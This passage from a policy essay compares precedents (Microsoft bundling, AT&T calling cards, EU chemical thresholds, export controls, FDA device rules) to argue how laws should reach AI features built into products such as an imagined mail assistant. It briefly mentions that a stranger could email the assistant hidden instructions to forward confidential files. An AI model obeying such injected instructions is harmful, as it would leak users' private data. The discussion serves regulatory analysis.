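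Wald proposed weighing the benefits of a combination against evidence that people wanted its parts separately. Including a calculator in Windows would need little justification, because hardly anyone would buy such a simple program. Including a browser would need much more, because other companies were selling browsers. Courts could look at whether other makers of operating systems insisted on a particular browser, and whether Microsoft itself acted as if browsers were a separate market. Wald relied on *Jefferson Parish*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about a hospital that required surgical patients to use its chosen anaesthetists. The Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as two products, even though the hospital claimed practical benefits from supplying them together.

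The majority objected that nobody could predictably weigh technical benefits against evidence of separate markets. It added that integration always starts from things that used to be separate, so Wald's test would count against any new combination. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on past sales, but the majority's own test was too lenient, because a company that designs a product can often meet it by choosing how tightly the parts fit together.

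Three years later, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit considered the browser again, this time under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. All seven judges agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems, partly by the way it built the browser into Windows 98. Microsoft had removed Internet Explorer from the Windows tool for uninstalling programs. It had also put browser code in the same files as operating system code, so deleting those files would cripple Windows. Computer makers that could not remove Microsoft's browser were less likely to install a rival's, because they would have had to test and support both.

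Microsoft defended these two decisions only with general statements about the benefits of integration, and the court found neither justified. The court accepted a third decision, which made Windows 98 open Internet Explorer in some situations even if the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft gave specific technical reasons, including features that the rival browser did not support, and the government did not rebut them. Under the 1998 test, a plausible benefit from the integration as a whole had been enough, but in 2001 Microsoft had to justify each design decision that harmed competition.

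The court was more cautious about tying, or selling one product only to customers who also take another. The district court had treated the browser bundle as illegal per se, without any inquiry into its benefits. The per se rule applies if the two products are separate, the seller has power in the market for the first, customers have no choice about taking the second, and the tie affects a substantial volume of commerce.

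To decide whether there are two products, courts ask whether enough customers want them separately. They look at what customers buy when they have a choice, and at whether companies without market power sell the items together. In *Jefferson Parish*, only 27% of anaesthetists in other markets had financial relationships with hospitals, which suggested that hospitals did not need to bundle the two services. The reasoning is that if bundling saves enough money or trouble, few customers will buy the parts separately, as happened when spell checkers became part of word processors.

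The court thought this test worked poorly for new combinations because it relies on past evidence. The first carmaker to include a starter motor would have appeared to be selling two products, since other companies still sold starters separately. The boundary between one product and two can also move more than once. IBM's first disk drives, introduced in 1956, had built-in disks. When customers needed more storage than one disk could hold, IBM made the disks removable, and other companies began to sell them. When disks improved, IBM built them in again, and a maker of removable disks sued and lost.

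The court therefore set aside the finding of illegal tying and sent the claim back to be decided under the "rule of reason", in which a judge weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. It limited this approach to software on which other companies build their own programs. The Justice Department dropped the tying claim that September and settled the rest of the case two months later.

In Kaplow's terms, the per se test is close to a rule, and the rule of reason is a standard. The court preferred the standard partly because it had found only four earlier antitrust cases about tying programs to software platforms, too few to justify a general prohibition. Economists use the same reasoning to favor standards for questions that seldom arise. The choice also meant further delay. More than six years had passed since the first conduct in dispute, and the judges remarked that "six years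 seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

An AI law that exempted "integrated" features under the 1998 test would exempt most embedded AI. The imaginary mail assistant reads the thread open on the screen and puts its draft straight into the reply window. A separate chatbot cannot do this as conveniently, so the mail company could easily make a plausible claim of some advantage. Evidence of separate demand would not help much either. People do use chatbots separately, but that is evidence about competition, and a regulator cannot use it to tell whether a summary is likely to leave out a patient's chest pain.

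### An advertisement in a phone call

US telephone companies contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone service for people with low incomes and in rural areas. During the calling card dispute, whether a company had to contribute depended on how the law classified its service. The provider of a "telecommunications service", which carries information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, had to contribute. A provider could avoid contributing if its service was an "information service", which offers a capability for such things as storing, retrieving or making available information.

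Prepaid calling cards let people make long-distance calls without an account. The caller dials a central computer, enters the number printed on the card and then dials the person they want to reach. AT&T's "enhanced" card worked the same way, except that the caller had to wait through an advertisement from the shop that sold the card before dialing that person.

AT&T argued that the recorded message made the whole service an information service. It also argued that the message was a separate communication between the caller and the computer. If so, a call between two people in Texas routed through a computer in another state would count as interstate. AT&T would then avoid the fees that local phone companies charged for calls within a state, which AT&T said could reach 14 cents a minute at each end.

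AT&T acted on the first argument long before anyone ruled on it, and stopped contributing on these cards in 1999. In May 2003 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, for a ruling. In a November 2004 financial filing, it reported that treating the cards as information services had saved it $160 million in contributions. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, calculated that the money would have subsidised phone service for more than six million low-income customers for three months. Meanwhile, other companies and their customers paid more to make up the difference.

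The FCC rejected AT&T's claim on two grounds in *AT&T Corp. Petition for Declaratory Ruling Regarding Enhanced Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2005). First, AT&T did not "offer" its customers anything except phone calls, because the packaging did not mention the advertisements, AT&T did not charge for the time spent listening to them, and callers had not agreed to hear them. Second, the advertisements were "incidental" because they did not change the fundamental character of the service. For the same reason, they did not split one call into two, just as the phrase "Thank you for using AT&T" would not.

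AT&T cited a 1987 decision in which the FCC had treated recorded advertisements as an enhanced service, the earlier name for much the same category. Callers in that case chose what they wanted to hear about, such as restaurants or shops, whereas AT&T's callers had no choice and had to wait. The FCC ordered AT&T to correct its reports and pay for the whole period since it began selling the cards, and told companies with similar cards to do the same.

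Three months before this decision, AT&T had asked about two new versions of the card. One gave callers a menu before the advertisement, letting them press a key to hear about a shop's special offers or add minutes to the card. The other carried part of the call over AT&T's internet network. By giving callers a choice, the menu addressed the weakness that the FCC would find in the original card. The FCC left both versions for a later proceeding and asked the industry, among other things, how often customers used the extra features and whether anyone bought the cards for those features.

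Two commissioners objected to the delay. Michael Copps doubted that the legal boundary should depend on whether an automated voice invites callers to press 1 for more information. Jonathan Adelstein noted that AT&T was already using the new versions, and that companies would gain or lose customers depending on how much legal risk they were willing to take. While the law is unclear, a company that reads it cautiously pays costs that a bolder competitor avoids, and may have to copy the competitor to survive. This problem is easily overlooked in arguments about rules and standards.

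The FCC closed both routes in *Regulation of Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2006). It held that the menu and the phone call were not functionally integrated, because a caller used them one at a time and could make calls without using the other menu features. Putting two services on one card did not change the legal category of either. The FCC also classified cards that carried calls over the internet as a telephone service, since customers used ordinary phones at both ends and noticed no difference.

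The commissioners made the internet ruling retroactive but applied the menu ruling only from 31 October 2006, because the law had been unclear and back payments would have been a "manifest injustice". A federal appeals court rejected that exception in 2007.

The FCC also decided to treat every prepaid card as a telephone service from then on, and a company that thought its new card was different could ask for a ruling or an exemption. Previously, a company could decide for itself that it was exempt and wait to see whether the FCC disagreed. Card providers also had to file quarterly certifications stating their calling minutes by type and the share of revenue subject to contributions, and a company officer had to sign them under penalty of perjury. It took the FCC seven years and two proceedings to stop card providers from avoiding the duty by adding a new feature.

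### Random rewards in a football game

Loot boxes are video game items whose contents players don't know until they open them. In the Ultimate Team mode of Electronic Arts' FIFA football games, players build a team from virtual footballers, many of whom come in random packs. Players can earn packs by playing or buy them with real money.

Dutch law prohibits anyone without a licence from offering a chance to win prizes if chance picks the winners and participants generally have no predominant influence over the result. The Dutch gambling regulator decided that the randomised packs in Electronic Arts' FIFA video games broke this law and threatened the company with penalties of up to €10 million. A court in The Hague upheld the decision in 2020, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned it in March 2022.

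The case depended on whether opening a pack was a game in its own right. The Council of State held that it was not, because players mostly obtained packs through the football game and used the contents there, so the packs added an element of chance to a game of skill. Chance determines everything a player receives from a pack, but skill matters more in the football game as a whole, so judging the two together put the packs outside the law.

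Austrian courts have disagreed about whether FIFA packs are gambling. A district court in Hermagor ruled in 2023 that they were and ordered Sony, which had sold them through its PlayStation store, to refund a player. Other Austrian courts have sided with the companies.

Belgian law avoids the Dutch problem because a game can count as gambling even if chance plays only a minor part, so placing the packs inside a game of skill doesn't exempt them. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in several games, including FIFA 18, were illegal. Electronic Arts later stopped selling the virtual currency for packs in Belgium.

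The broader definition did not remove paid random rewards from the market. Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, found them in 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022. Xiao counted games that sold random rewards, whether or not a court had found them unlawful, and some publishers might have had a defence. Even so, the ban has not had much effect. A few well-known publishers complied, but many others apparently expected no action against them.

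### The same arguments for a mail assistant

The legal arguments in these cases transfer to embedded AI, but a test that defeated one company's argument could help another.

| Argument | Where a company used it | A mail company's version |
|---|---|---|
| The parts form an integrated product | Microsoft, successfully in 1998 and with less success in 2001 | The assistant works directly on the open thread, so it is part of the mail program |
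| An added feature changes the category | AT&T, unsuccessfully | The assistant is a minor addition, and the product is still mail software |
| The feature is not a product of its own | Electronic Arts, successfully in the Netherlands | Nobody can buy or use the assistant outside the mail program |

In the AT&T decision, the regulator ignored a trivial addition and asked what customers were really buying. That approach works against evasion only when the law covers the product's main function, as it did with AT&T's telephone calls, where the addition was harmless. People subscribe to the mail program for the mail, which needs little regulation, and the assistant is the addition. A regulator that asked about the "fundamental character" of the whole service could conclude that it was mail software and leave the assistant unregulated.

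The FCC's 2006 test has a similar limitation. It kept the phone call separate from the menu because callers used them one at a time. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that users open with a button in their mail program would probably count as separate from the program. An assistant that reads every thread and writes in the reply window would be harder to separate, so deeper integration would reduce the company's legal duties even though it gives the assistant more access to the user's data and lets it do more damage.

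Lawmakers can avoid this by applying a duty to the function, whether a company sells it alone or inside another product, as some product laws already do for components. For the mail program, the law could cover any feature that sends messages without the user's confirmation. The company could still redesign the assistant to ask first, but that would remove the danger the law was meant to address. The law would apply even if the assistant were integrated, incidental or impossible to buy separately.

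Better wording would have helped in the Netherlands, where the regulator tried to act but the law did not cover the packs. It would also have helped the Justice Department in 1998, because the decree contained an undefined exemption. Belgium already had a broad definition but needed inspections, penalties or checks by the app stores that sold the games. The FCC eventually read the law broadly enough to cover AT&T's cards, but by then the company had been classifying them itself for years.

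That last problem is likely to recur with AI features, because a company can add one in an overnight update, decide privately that a law does not apply and tell nobody. Lawmakers could require large integrators to report such decisions, with a short explanation, when they release a feature that the law comes close to covering. The regulator could then respond to common arguments for all companies at once, before those that had complied lost customers to those that had not.

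## Which laws follow a component into the finished product?

A duty meant to cover a function inside any host product must apply to a unit smaller than the whole product. EU chemicals law shows why the choice of unit matters. For years, European authorities interpreted the same numerical threshold in two ways, and under one interpretation a company could escape a duty by attaching a part to something heavier.

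### The weight of a part

REACH (2006), the EU's main regulation on chemicals, imposes two duties on companies whose goods contain "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer or build up in the environment. Producers and importers must notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and suppliers must give customers enough information to use the goods safely, including at least the substance's name. Both duties apply only if the substance makes up more than 0.1% of the weight of an "article", meaning an object whose shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition does.

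Under REACH, a bicycle is an article, and so are its plastic handlebars. The regulation did not specify which article's weight companies should use when applying its threshold. In 2011 the European Commission and ECHA told them to use the weight of the whole product, but five member states and Norway disagreed. France published a notice applying the threshold to each part, and two French retail federations challenged it in court.

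Suppose a 2 g grip contains 1% of a listed substance, and a company sells it on a tool that weighs 500 g in total.

- Substance in the grip: 2 g × 1% = 0.02 g
- Share of the whole tool: 0.02 ÷ 500 = 0.004%
- Share of the grip: 0.02 ÷ 2 = 1%

The substance makes up 0.004% of the whole tool's weight, below the 0.1% threshold, so neither duty applies. It makes up 1% of the grip's weight, ten times the threshold. The substance would have to make up a quarter of the grip's weight before the tool reached 0.1%, and an even larger share if the tool were heavier. A shop would also have to tell customers about the substance if it sold the grip as a spare part, but not if it sold the same grip attached to the tool.

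The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 10 September 2015, in Case C-106/14, that the threshold applies to each part. Its *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015) explains that REACH has no special provision for products made of several articles, so the judges saw no need to distinguish a part inside a product from the same part on its own.

An advocate general, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, had recommended much the same. Kokott (2015), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015*, rejected Ireland's argument that a part loses its own function once someone installs it. Kokott reasoned that the function of handlebars is to be part of a bicycle, and that many parts, such as screws, do nothing by themselves. Under this reasoning, a mail company could not escape a duty by arguing that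 the feature is not a product of its own, though that argument worked for Electronic Arts in the Netherlands.

Under the judges' ruling, an EU toolmaker that buys its grips need not notify ECHA about them, because the grips' maker must do so. A company that imports finished tools must notify ECHA about every part that meets the conditions, even if its foreign suppliers are slow to provide information. Everyone who sells the tool must pass on the substance's name.

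The duty to notify also applies only above one tonne of the substance per company per year. At 0.02 g per grip, that means over 50 million tools. The duty to inform customers has no minimum quantity, so it would apply to far more toolmakers.

The retail federations put the cost of testing a shoe at €2,200 to €2,400 if it is treated as one article, and €22,800 if each part is tested. Kokott was not convinced, because ECHA's own method for the whole product was to measure each part and then calculate the total. Checking whether a part is over a threshold is also easier than working out its exact share. Under the whole-product reading, importers could save money only by estimating, which the Commission had suggested at the hearing for clear cases.

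The judgment left companies to work out which components to assess, according to *Highest EU Court*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. An electronic product can have thousands of components, some of which contain other components. Many companies had also organised their supply chains around the Commission's reading. The ruling took effect immediately because it did not require any change to REACH, as Jones Day's *EU Court Clarifies Article Containing SVHC but Questions Remain* (2015) pointed out.

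These costs are easier to justify because the duties only require a company to report a substance and tell customers its name. They don't stop the company from selling the product. A threshold that applied to every part would be much harder to defend if exceeding it meant a €500,000 audit.

### A missile sensor in an airliner

Under US arms export law, the State Department controls exports of items on the US Munitions List. A listed item stays controlled when a company builds it into a civil product, whatever its share of that product, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Exporters call this the see-through rule.

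Its best-known test involved the QRS-11, a gyroscope chip an inch across that also helped guide the Maverick missile. The State Department decided in 1993 that the chip had significant military uses, so exporting it required a licence. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 airliners with the chip in their flight instruments, 19 of them to China, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). The chip sold for less than $2,000, roughly 0.003% of the aircraft's price of about $60 million, which is about the same as the substance's share of the whole tool.

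Boeing kept exporting aircraft after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction. In late 2003, President Bush had to sign a waiver before two more aircraft could go to China. Boeing settled in 2006 for $15 million, then the largest fine under the Arms Export Control Act, and accepted the department's authority to decide which technologies the law covers.

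The regulations did not state the see-through rule in general terms until 2022. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) presented the new paragraph as the department's existing interpretation, and the wording remains in the current text. If it had been there in 2000, Boeing's legal argument would have been much weaker.

Boeing also argued that an enemy who wanted the sensor had easier ways to get it than buying an airliner and taking its instruments apart. This is a good argument that the rule covered too much, and the government largely accepted it. In January 2004 the State Department made an exception for certain sensors built into backup instruments for civil aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) put those sensors under the Commerce Department's lighter controls, while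 loose ones generally stayed with the State Department. Foreign aircraft containing the sensor remained under US control, however small a share of the aircraft's value it was. The current Commerce regulations no longer include that provision on foreign aircraft.

The exception came a decade after the 1993 decision, but it was sensibly based on how easily someone could remove the dangerous part from the finished product. That may be much easier with embedded AI. Removing a chip from an airliner requires tools and access to the aircraft, whereas someone who wants to use the model behind a mail assistant for another purpose may only have to type an unrelated request.

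A company unsure whether its product is on the Munitions List can ask the State Department, which must give a preliminary response within 10 working days. If there is no final decision after 45 days, the company can request faster treatment. The procedure relies on honest applications. Two instrument suppliers, Goodrich and L-3, agreed to a $7 million settlement over the same chip, partly because the government alleged that they had left important facts out of such a request, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*.

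### Ignoring small shares

The Commerce Department's controls on other sensitive goods take nearly the opposite approach. They can apply to a foreign-made product because it contains controlled American parts, but usually only if those parts make up enough of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the limit at 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a short list of embargoed countries.

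For example, suppose a $3,000 American part makes up 20% of a $15,000 foreign machine. These controls apply if the machine goes to Cuba but not if it goes to Brazil. If the maker adds better foreign parts and sells the machine for $30,000, the American share falls to 10% and the controls no longer apply even for Cuba, although the American part is the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security says companies must use fair market values and cannot reduce them through depreciation. This limits accounting manipulation, but makers can still lower the American share by adding foreign parts.

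This approach saves tracing and licensing costs on products with little American content, and it keeps US law from covering much of world trade. It works badly when a small part is dangerous, so the regulations set no minimum share for certain goods. For example, a foreign machine for making advanced computer chips can fall under US control if it contains one American chip and is going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

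The same regulations define "bundled" software, whereas the 1995 Microsoft decree did not define "integrated" products. Software is bundled if a company exports it with an item and has configured it for that item, even if the two are not physically joined. The definition is clear, but it gives companies a reason to bundle, because software in the least restricted categories can count towards the permitted share when it comes with a machine but has no such allowance when a company exports it separately.

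### Encryption that supports another function

Encryption is probably the closest precedent for embedded AI, because it spread from specialised products into ordinary ones and usually works without the user noticing. Governments control exports of strong encryption, and by the 2000s these controls covered many products that had little to do with secrecy.

In December 2009, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to narrow them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items*, the change removed controls from many products in which encryption only supports the primary function. The controls still cover communications and networking systems, and products whose primary function is information security, computing, or storing or processing information.

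The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives the example of a vending machine that sends encrypted messages when it runs out of soda. The machine is exempt from this export control on encryption because its main purpose is to sell drinks, and encryption only helps it do so. A chat app is controlled because its purpose is communication, but an app that a car repair shop uses only to tell customers about repairs is exempt. A general-purpose laptop is also controlled, but a child's laptop that can only reach one literacy website is exempt.

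A separate provision covers built-in components. If a built-in component performs encryption that supports a secondary function of the product, officials consider whether they would control that component on its own. A car with an ordinary mobile phone built in is exempt because the phone would be exempt. If the phone were a controlled model, the car would be controlled too. The exemption depends on the host product's main purpose, but a company can't always avoid the controls by building a controlled component into another product.

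A similar exemption for AI would probably cover the imaginary mail assistant, since summaries and drafts help people deal with their mail. (The mail program's encryption would not be exempt, because the Bureau counts email systems as communications products.) But the clinic's patients would not be any safer just because the assistant's work was ancillary to mail.

The makers of the exempt laptop and repair app have also limited each to one task. Being limited in this way would be a better condition for AI than supporting the host product's main function. A regulator could test for it by sending the same dangerous requests directly to the model and through the mail assistant. If the model alone answered 60 out of 200 and the assistant answered 55, building the model into a mail program would have limited it very little. If the assistant answered only two, the case for lighter duties would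 be much stronger.

### Core functionality in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Makers of most products can check their own compliance, but products in the categories the Act lists as "important" or "critical" face stricter procedures. Routers, operating systems and password managers are in the lower class of important products. Firewalls are in the higher class, where an outside body must check each product unless it is free and open-source software.

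Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a product's class depends on its "core functionality", meaning the main features it needs to serve its intended purpose. Building in a listed component does not by itself put the host product in the stricter class. In the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, a smartphone does not count as an operating system merely because it contains one. A router with a built-in firewall stays in the lower class. The router's maker can assess the whole product itself if it applies a recognised technical standard for routers and takes further measures against the firewall's risks, although a firewall sold separately would need an outside assessment.

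The Commission published the draft in March 2026 and adopted the final guidance on 27 July. The final version keeps the test, under which a product has one core functionality and ancillary functions don't change its class, according to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The Act's duty to report attacks and serious incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

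The guidance is not legally binding, and a court rejected ECHA's guidance on chemicals after four years. That is less likely to happen here because the Cyber Resilience Act itself states that integration alone does not change the class, whereas REACH contained nothing to support treating parts inside a product differently.

This test has a much smaller effect than the 1998 Microsoft test, though it looks as lenient. It determines only who checks the product and how. The maker must still assess the security risks of the whole product, including its components, and meet the Act's requirements. By contrast, the encryption controls do not apply at all to an exempt vending machine.

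The draft guidance also forbids makers from misdescribing a product's core functionality to avoid a stricter procedure, for example by playing down a feature in the technical documents while promoting it in advertisements. A regulator can check for this by comparing the company's existing documents.

The Act's list of important products includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes but not mail programs, so adding an AI assistant to a mail program would normally leave the program in the ordinary class. Selling the assistant separately could change this, because the final guidance treats modules that customers can buy or subscribe to on their own as separate products, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The company would then have to classify the assistant by its own core functionality, which it can avoid by including the assistant free in an update.

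The update could still trigger duties, because under the guidance a product counts as new and needs a new assessment if an update changes its intended purpose or significantly alters its security risks. A mail assistant could well alter the risks that much, since a stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward confidential files. For programs already on the market before the Act fully applies, such an update does not oblige the maker to bring the whole program into compliance.

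Coverage also depends on how the software is delivered. The Act covers an app that users install, along with remote processing that the manufacturer designs or takes responsibility for and that the app needs for one of its functions. It doesn't cover a program that people only open in a browser. A mail assistant could therefore be covered on a phone but exempt on the web, even though it would read the same mailbox. It is less clear whether a licensed model running on an AI company's servers counts as the mail company's own remote processing.

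### What could replace weight for an AI feature

Some of the obvious measures regulators could apply to an embedded AI feature shrink as the host product grows. The figures below for the mail program are invented.

| Measure | Mail assistant | If the company adds other features and users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's licence fee as a share of the subscription price | €6 of €100, or 6% | Falls |
| People who use the assistant as a share of all users | 3 million of 50 million, or 6% | Falls |
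| Messages the assistant sends without confirmation | 400,000 a day | Stays the same |
| Summaries that leave out an urgent symptom | 1 in 50, or 2% | Stays the same |

The first measure resembles the Commerce Department's share of value, and at 6% the assistant would fall below even the stricter limit. Share of value makes little sense for software, because a cheap model can do a lot of harm and a free service has no price from which to calculate a share. Model size is no better a measure, because a company can move the model from the user's device to a server.

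The error rate is closer to the share of a chemical in a part, provided that the regulator divides by the number of summaries the assistant wrote. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages, the assistant summarises 50 of them, and one summary leaves out a patient's chest pain. The assistant has failed on 0.1% of all messages but on 2% of its own summaries. Under a 1% limit, a company that counted every message would be well within the law, just as the toolmaker was when it weighed the whole tool.

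Error rates are much harder to measure than weight. One error in 50 summaries is consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 11%. If the true rate were 2%, a tester would need roughly 800 summaries to have a good chance of showing that it was above 1%. The result would also depend on which messages the tester chose, so a regulator would have to fix the test set. It would also have to keep the set secret or replace it regularly to stop companies from designing for it.

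A listed capability, such as sending messages without confirmation, is simpler to check because an engineer can find it in the assistant's permissions without estimating an error rate. A law could cover every assistant with that capability, much as the State Department controls a listed sensor whatever its price. It would also cover an assistant that only accepts meeting invitations, so it would be too broad, like the controls on Boeing's chip.

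AI also differs from chemicals in that its risks can depend on how it is installed, which affects the choice of unit. The grip contains 1% of the substance whether or not it is on the tool, but a general-purpose model cannot send anyone's mail until an integrator connects it to a mailbox. The integrator's instructions also affect how often the model leaves things out. Tests of the model alone, or a threshold for the computing power used to train it, would miss these risks. The better unit is the feature as installed in the host product. US regulators take roughly this approach to medical software that performs several functions.

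Tracing should be easier than it is for shoes, because a mail company usually knows which company's model it is paying for. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, a formal record of a product's software components and where they come from. If that record also had to name the AI model and its version, even when the model runs on another company's server, it would show when the integrator had replaced the model. A regulator could then require a new test of the feature.

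## How does medical device law treat an AI function inside a general product?

Since 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has had to regulate software one function at a time. A single feature can need the FDA's permission while the rest of the product stays outside device law. This comes close to regulating each feature as installed in its host product, which suits embedded AI. The weakness of this approach is that whether a feature counts as medical often depends on how its maker describes it.

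### One regulated function among several

In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. If a product combines device functions with other software functions, the FDA cannot regulate the other functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the device function.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a "distinct purpose of the product", so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The FDA treats hardware the same way, although Congress wrote the provision for software.

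Suppose the mail company adds a feature that examines photos attached to patients' emails and flags moles that could be cancerous. That feature would be a device function. The calendar and the thread summaries would still not be device functions, but the company would have to work out whether anything else in the program could make the mole detector less safe or less accurate. The FDA suggests checking whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation, or shares code, a screen or a processor with the device function. If the mail program compresses photos to save space, the compression might blur the edge of a mole, so the company would have to test the detector on compressed photos.

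The FDA gives the example of a phone app that detects skin cancer. The app's maker must show that the phone's camera takes good enough pictures, but the FDA does not evaluate the phone, and the maker does not have to test its electrical safety.

The FDA also recommends separating the device function from the rest of the product as far as possible, because that makes the function easier to review. Tighter integration brings more of the host product into the review, whereas under the 1998 Microsoft test it helped the company.

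Later changes get similar treatment. If the mail company replaced the model that writes its thread summaries, it would need to consider a new submission only if the change could significantly affect the mole detector. If a patient died or was seriously injured and the company could not tell which function was responsible, it would still have to report the event if the device might have caused the harm.

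A product can therefore have FDA clearance and contain functions that the FDA has never examined. The FDA addresses this with a statement in its public summary of the decision, where most users would not look.

EU guidance on medical software, issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, similarly recognizes that software can consist of modules, and only those with a medical purpose have to meet the rules for medical devices. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules, and modules that work together must be safe in combination. EU and US law differ more on what counts as medical. EU law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that advises doctors, and generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An advisory module could therefore need a certificate in Germany without having to meet any FDA requirements in the United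 States.

### Hearing aids in ordinary earbuds

People mostly buy Apple's AirPods Pro earbuds for music and calls. In September 2024 the FDA authorised the Hearing Aid Feature, software that lets compatible AirPods Pro serve as an over-the-counter hearing aid for adults who perceive a mild to moderate hearing loss. In a study of 118 people, those who set up the feature themselves reported about as much benefit as those who had a professional do it.

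The FDA (2024) put the software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, under a new regulation. According to the decision summary, *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)*, the regulation covers software for use with a "compatible wearable hardware platform". The device is therefore the software, which uses the earbuds as its platform.

Apple had used the route for new kinds of device, and its application took a little over nine months. The eyewear company Luxottica then used the new class for its Nuance Audio hearing software, which the FDA (2025) cleared four months after receiving the application. In Kaplow's terms, much of the effort of writing a rule went into Apple's application, and the next company could use that rule.

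Apple could not avoid the duty by bundling, the way AT&T had for several years. But Apple also wanted to call the feature a hearing aid. Earlier AirPods Pro software could already amplify the voice of someone facing the wearer, and Apple offered this feature without presenting it as treatment for hearing loss. A maker that does not want the medical label has much less reason to apply.

### A blood pressure estimate in a fitness band

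WHOOP sells a screenless fitness band with a subscription. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* explains that the wearer calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff, and a model then uses heart rate and blood flow during sleep to make the estimates. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. The company already had FDA clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, so it had experience with a product in which one function among several was regulated.

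WHOOP considered its new blood pressure feature exempt because the Cures Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it.

Under FDA regulations, a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as its maker's words, can show its intended use. In WHOOP's case, the FDA pointed to a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange, and to a website that promised "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP's disclaimers did not persuade the FDA, partly because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also disagreed that the feature was low risk. A falsely low reading could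 reassure someone who needed treatment, and untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke or heart failure.

In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the consultant Karow (2026) thought this reasoning went too far, since it would make a bathroom scale a medical device because weight is associated with obesity. Karow also criticized WHOOP for selling the feature only in its most expensive tier, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared, which could easily lead customers to conclude that it was medical too.

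WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (August 2025) reported. The decision later worked out in the company's favor.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its policy on wellness products. *General Wellness* (2026) allows a product that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin to qualify as a wellness product if the maker intends the output only for wellness. The product must not guide treatment or substitute for an authorised device, and if its values look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. It may not mention specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or claim to be medical grade. It may suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading, as long as it does not name a condition or call the reading abnormal.

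Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes this as a departure from the FDA's position in mid-2025. FDA staff said at an industry event that the basic tenets of the policy had not changed. That is true of the test, which still requires a wellness purpose and low risk, but the FDA reversed how it applies the test to blood pressure. In July it wrote that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, and in January it gave a wristband that does so as an example of a low-risk product. Validation addresses part of the danger, but the FDA does not intend to examine such products, so nobody outside the company has to check the validation before people rely on the readings.

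The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026, telling the company in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified feature. According to MedTech Dive, the changes included new boundaries on the dial to avoid implying that it classified blood pressure clinically. A WHOOP spokesperson described the changes as "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The band still estimates blood pressure, and people with hypertension can still see the estimate.

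WHOOP's position is also less secure than that of a company whose product Congress has excluded from device law. According to a table by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the statutory exclusion covers only software with a healthy-lifestyle purpose unrelated to disease. For other wellness products, the FDA chooses not to enforce the law. It could change that policy again, as it did between July and January, and a company that had built its business on the policy would have little to rely on.

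### Software that advises doctors

The Cures Act also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The exclusion has four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
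4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) revised the agency's interpretation in January 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to add worse options to a sound recommendation. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In practice, the software's maker will make that judgment first.

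The FDA (2026) illustrates the new boundary with pairs of similar functions, including these:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA still does |
|---|---|
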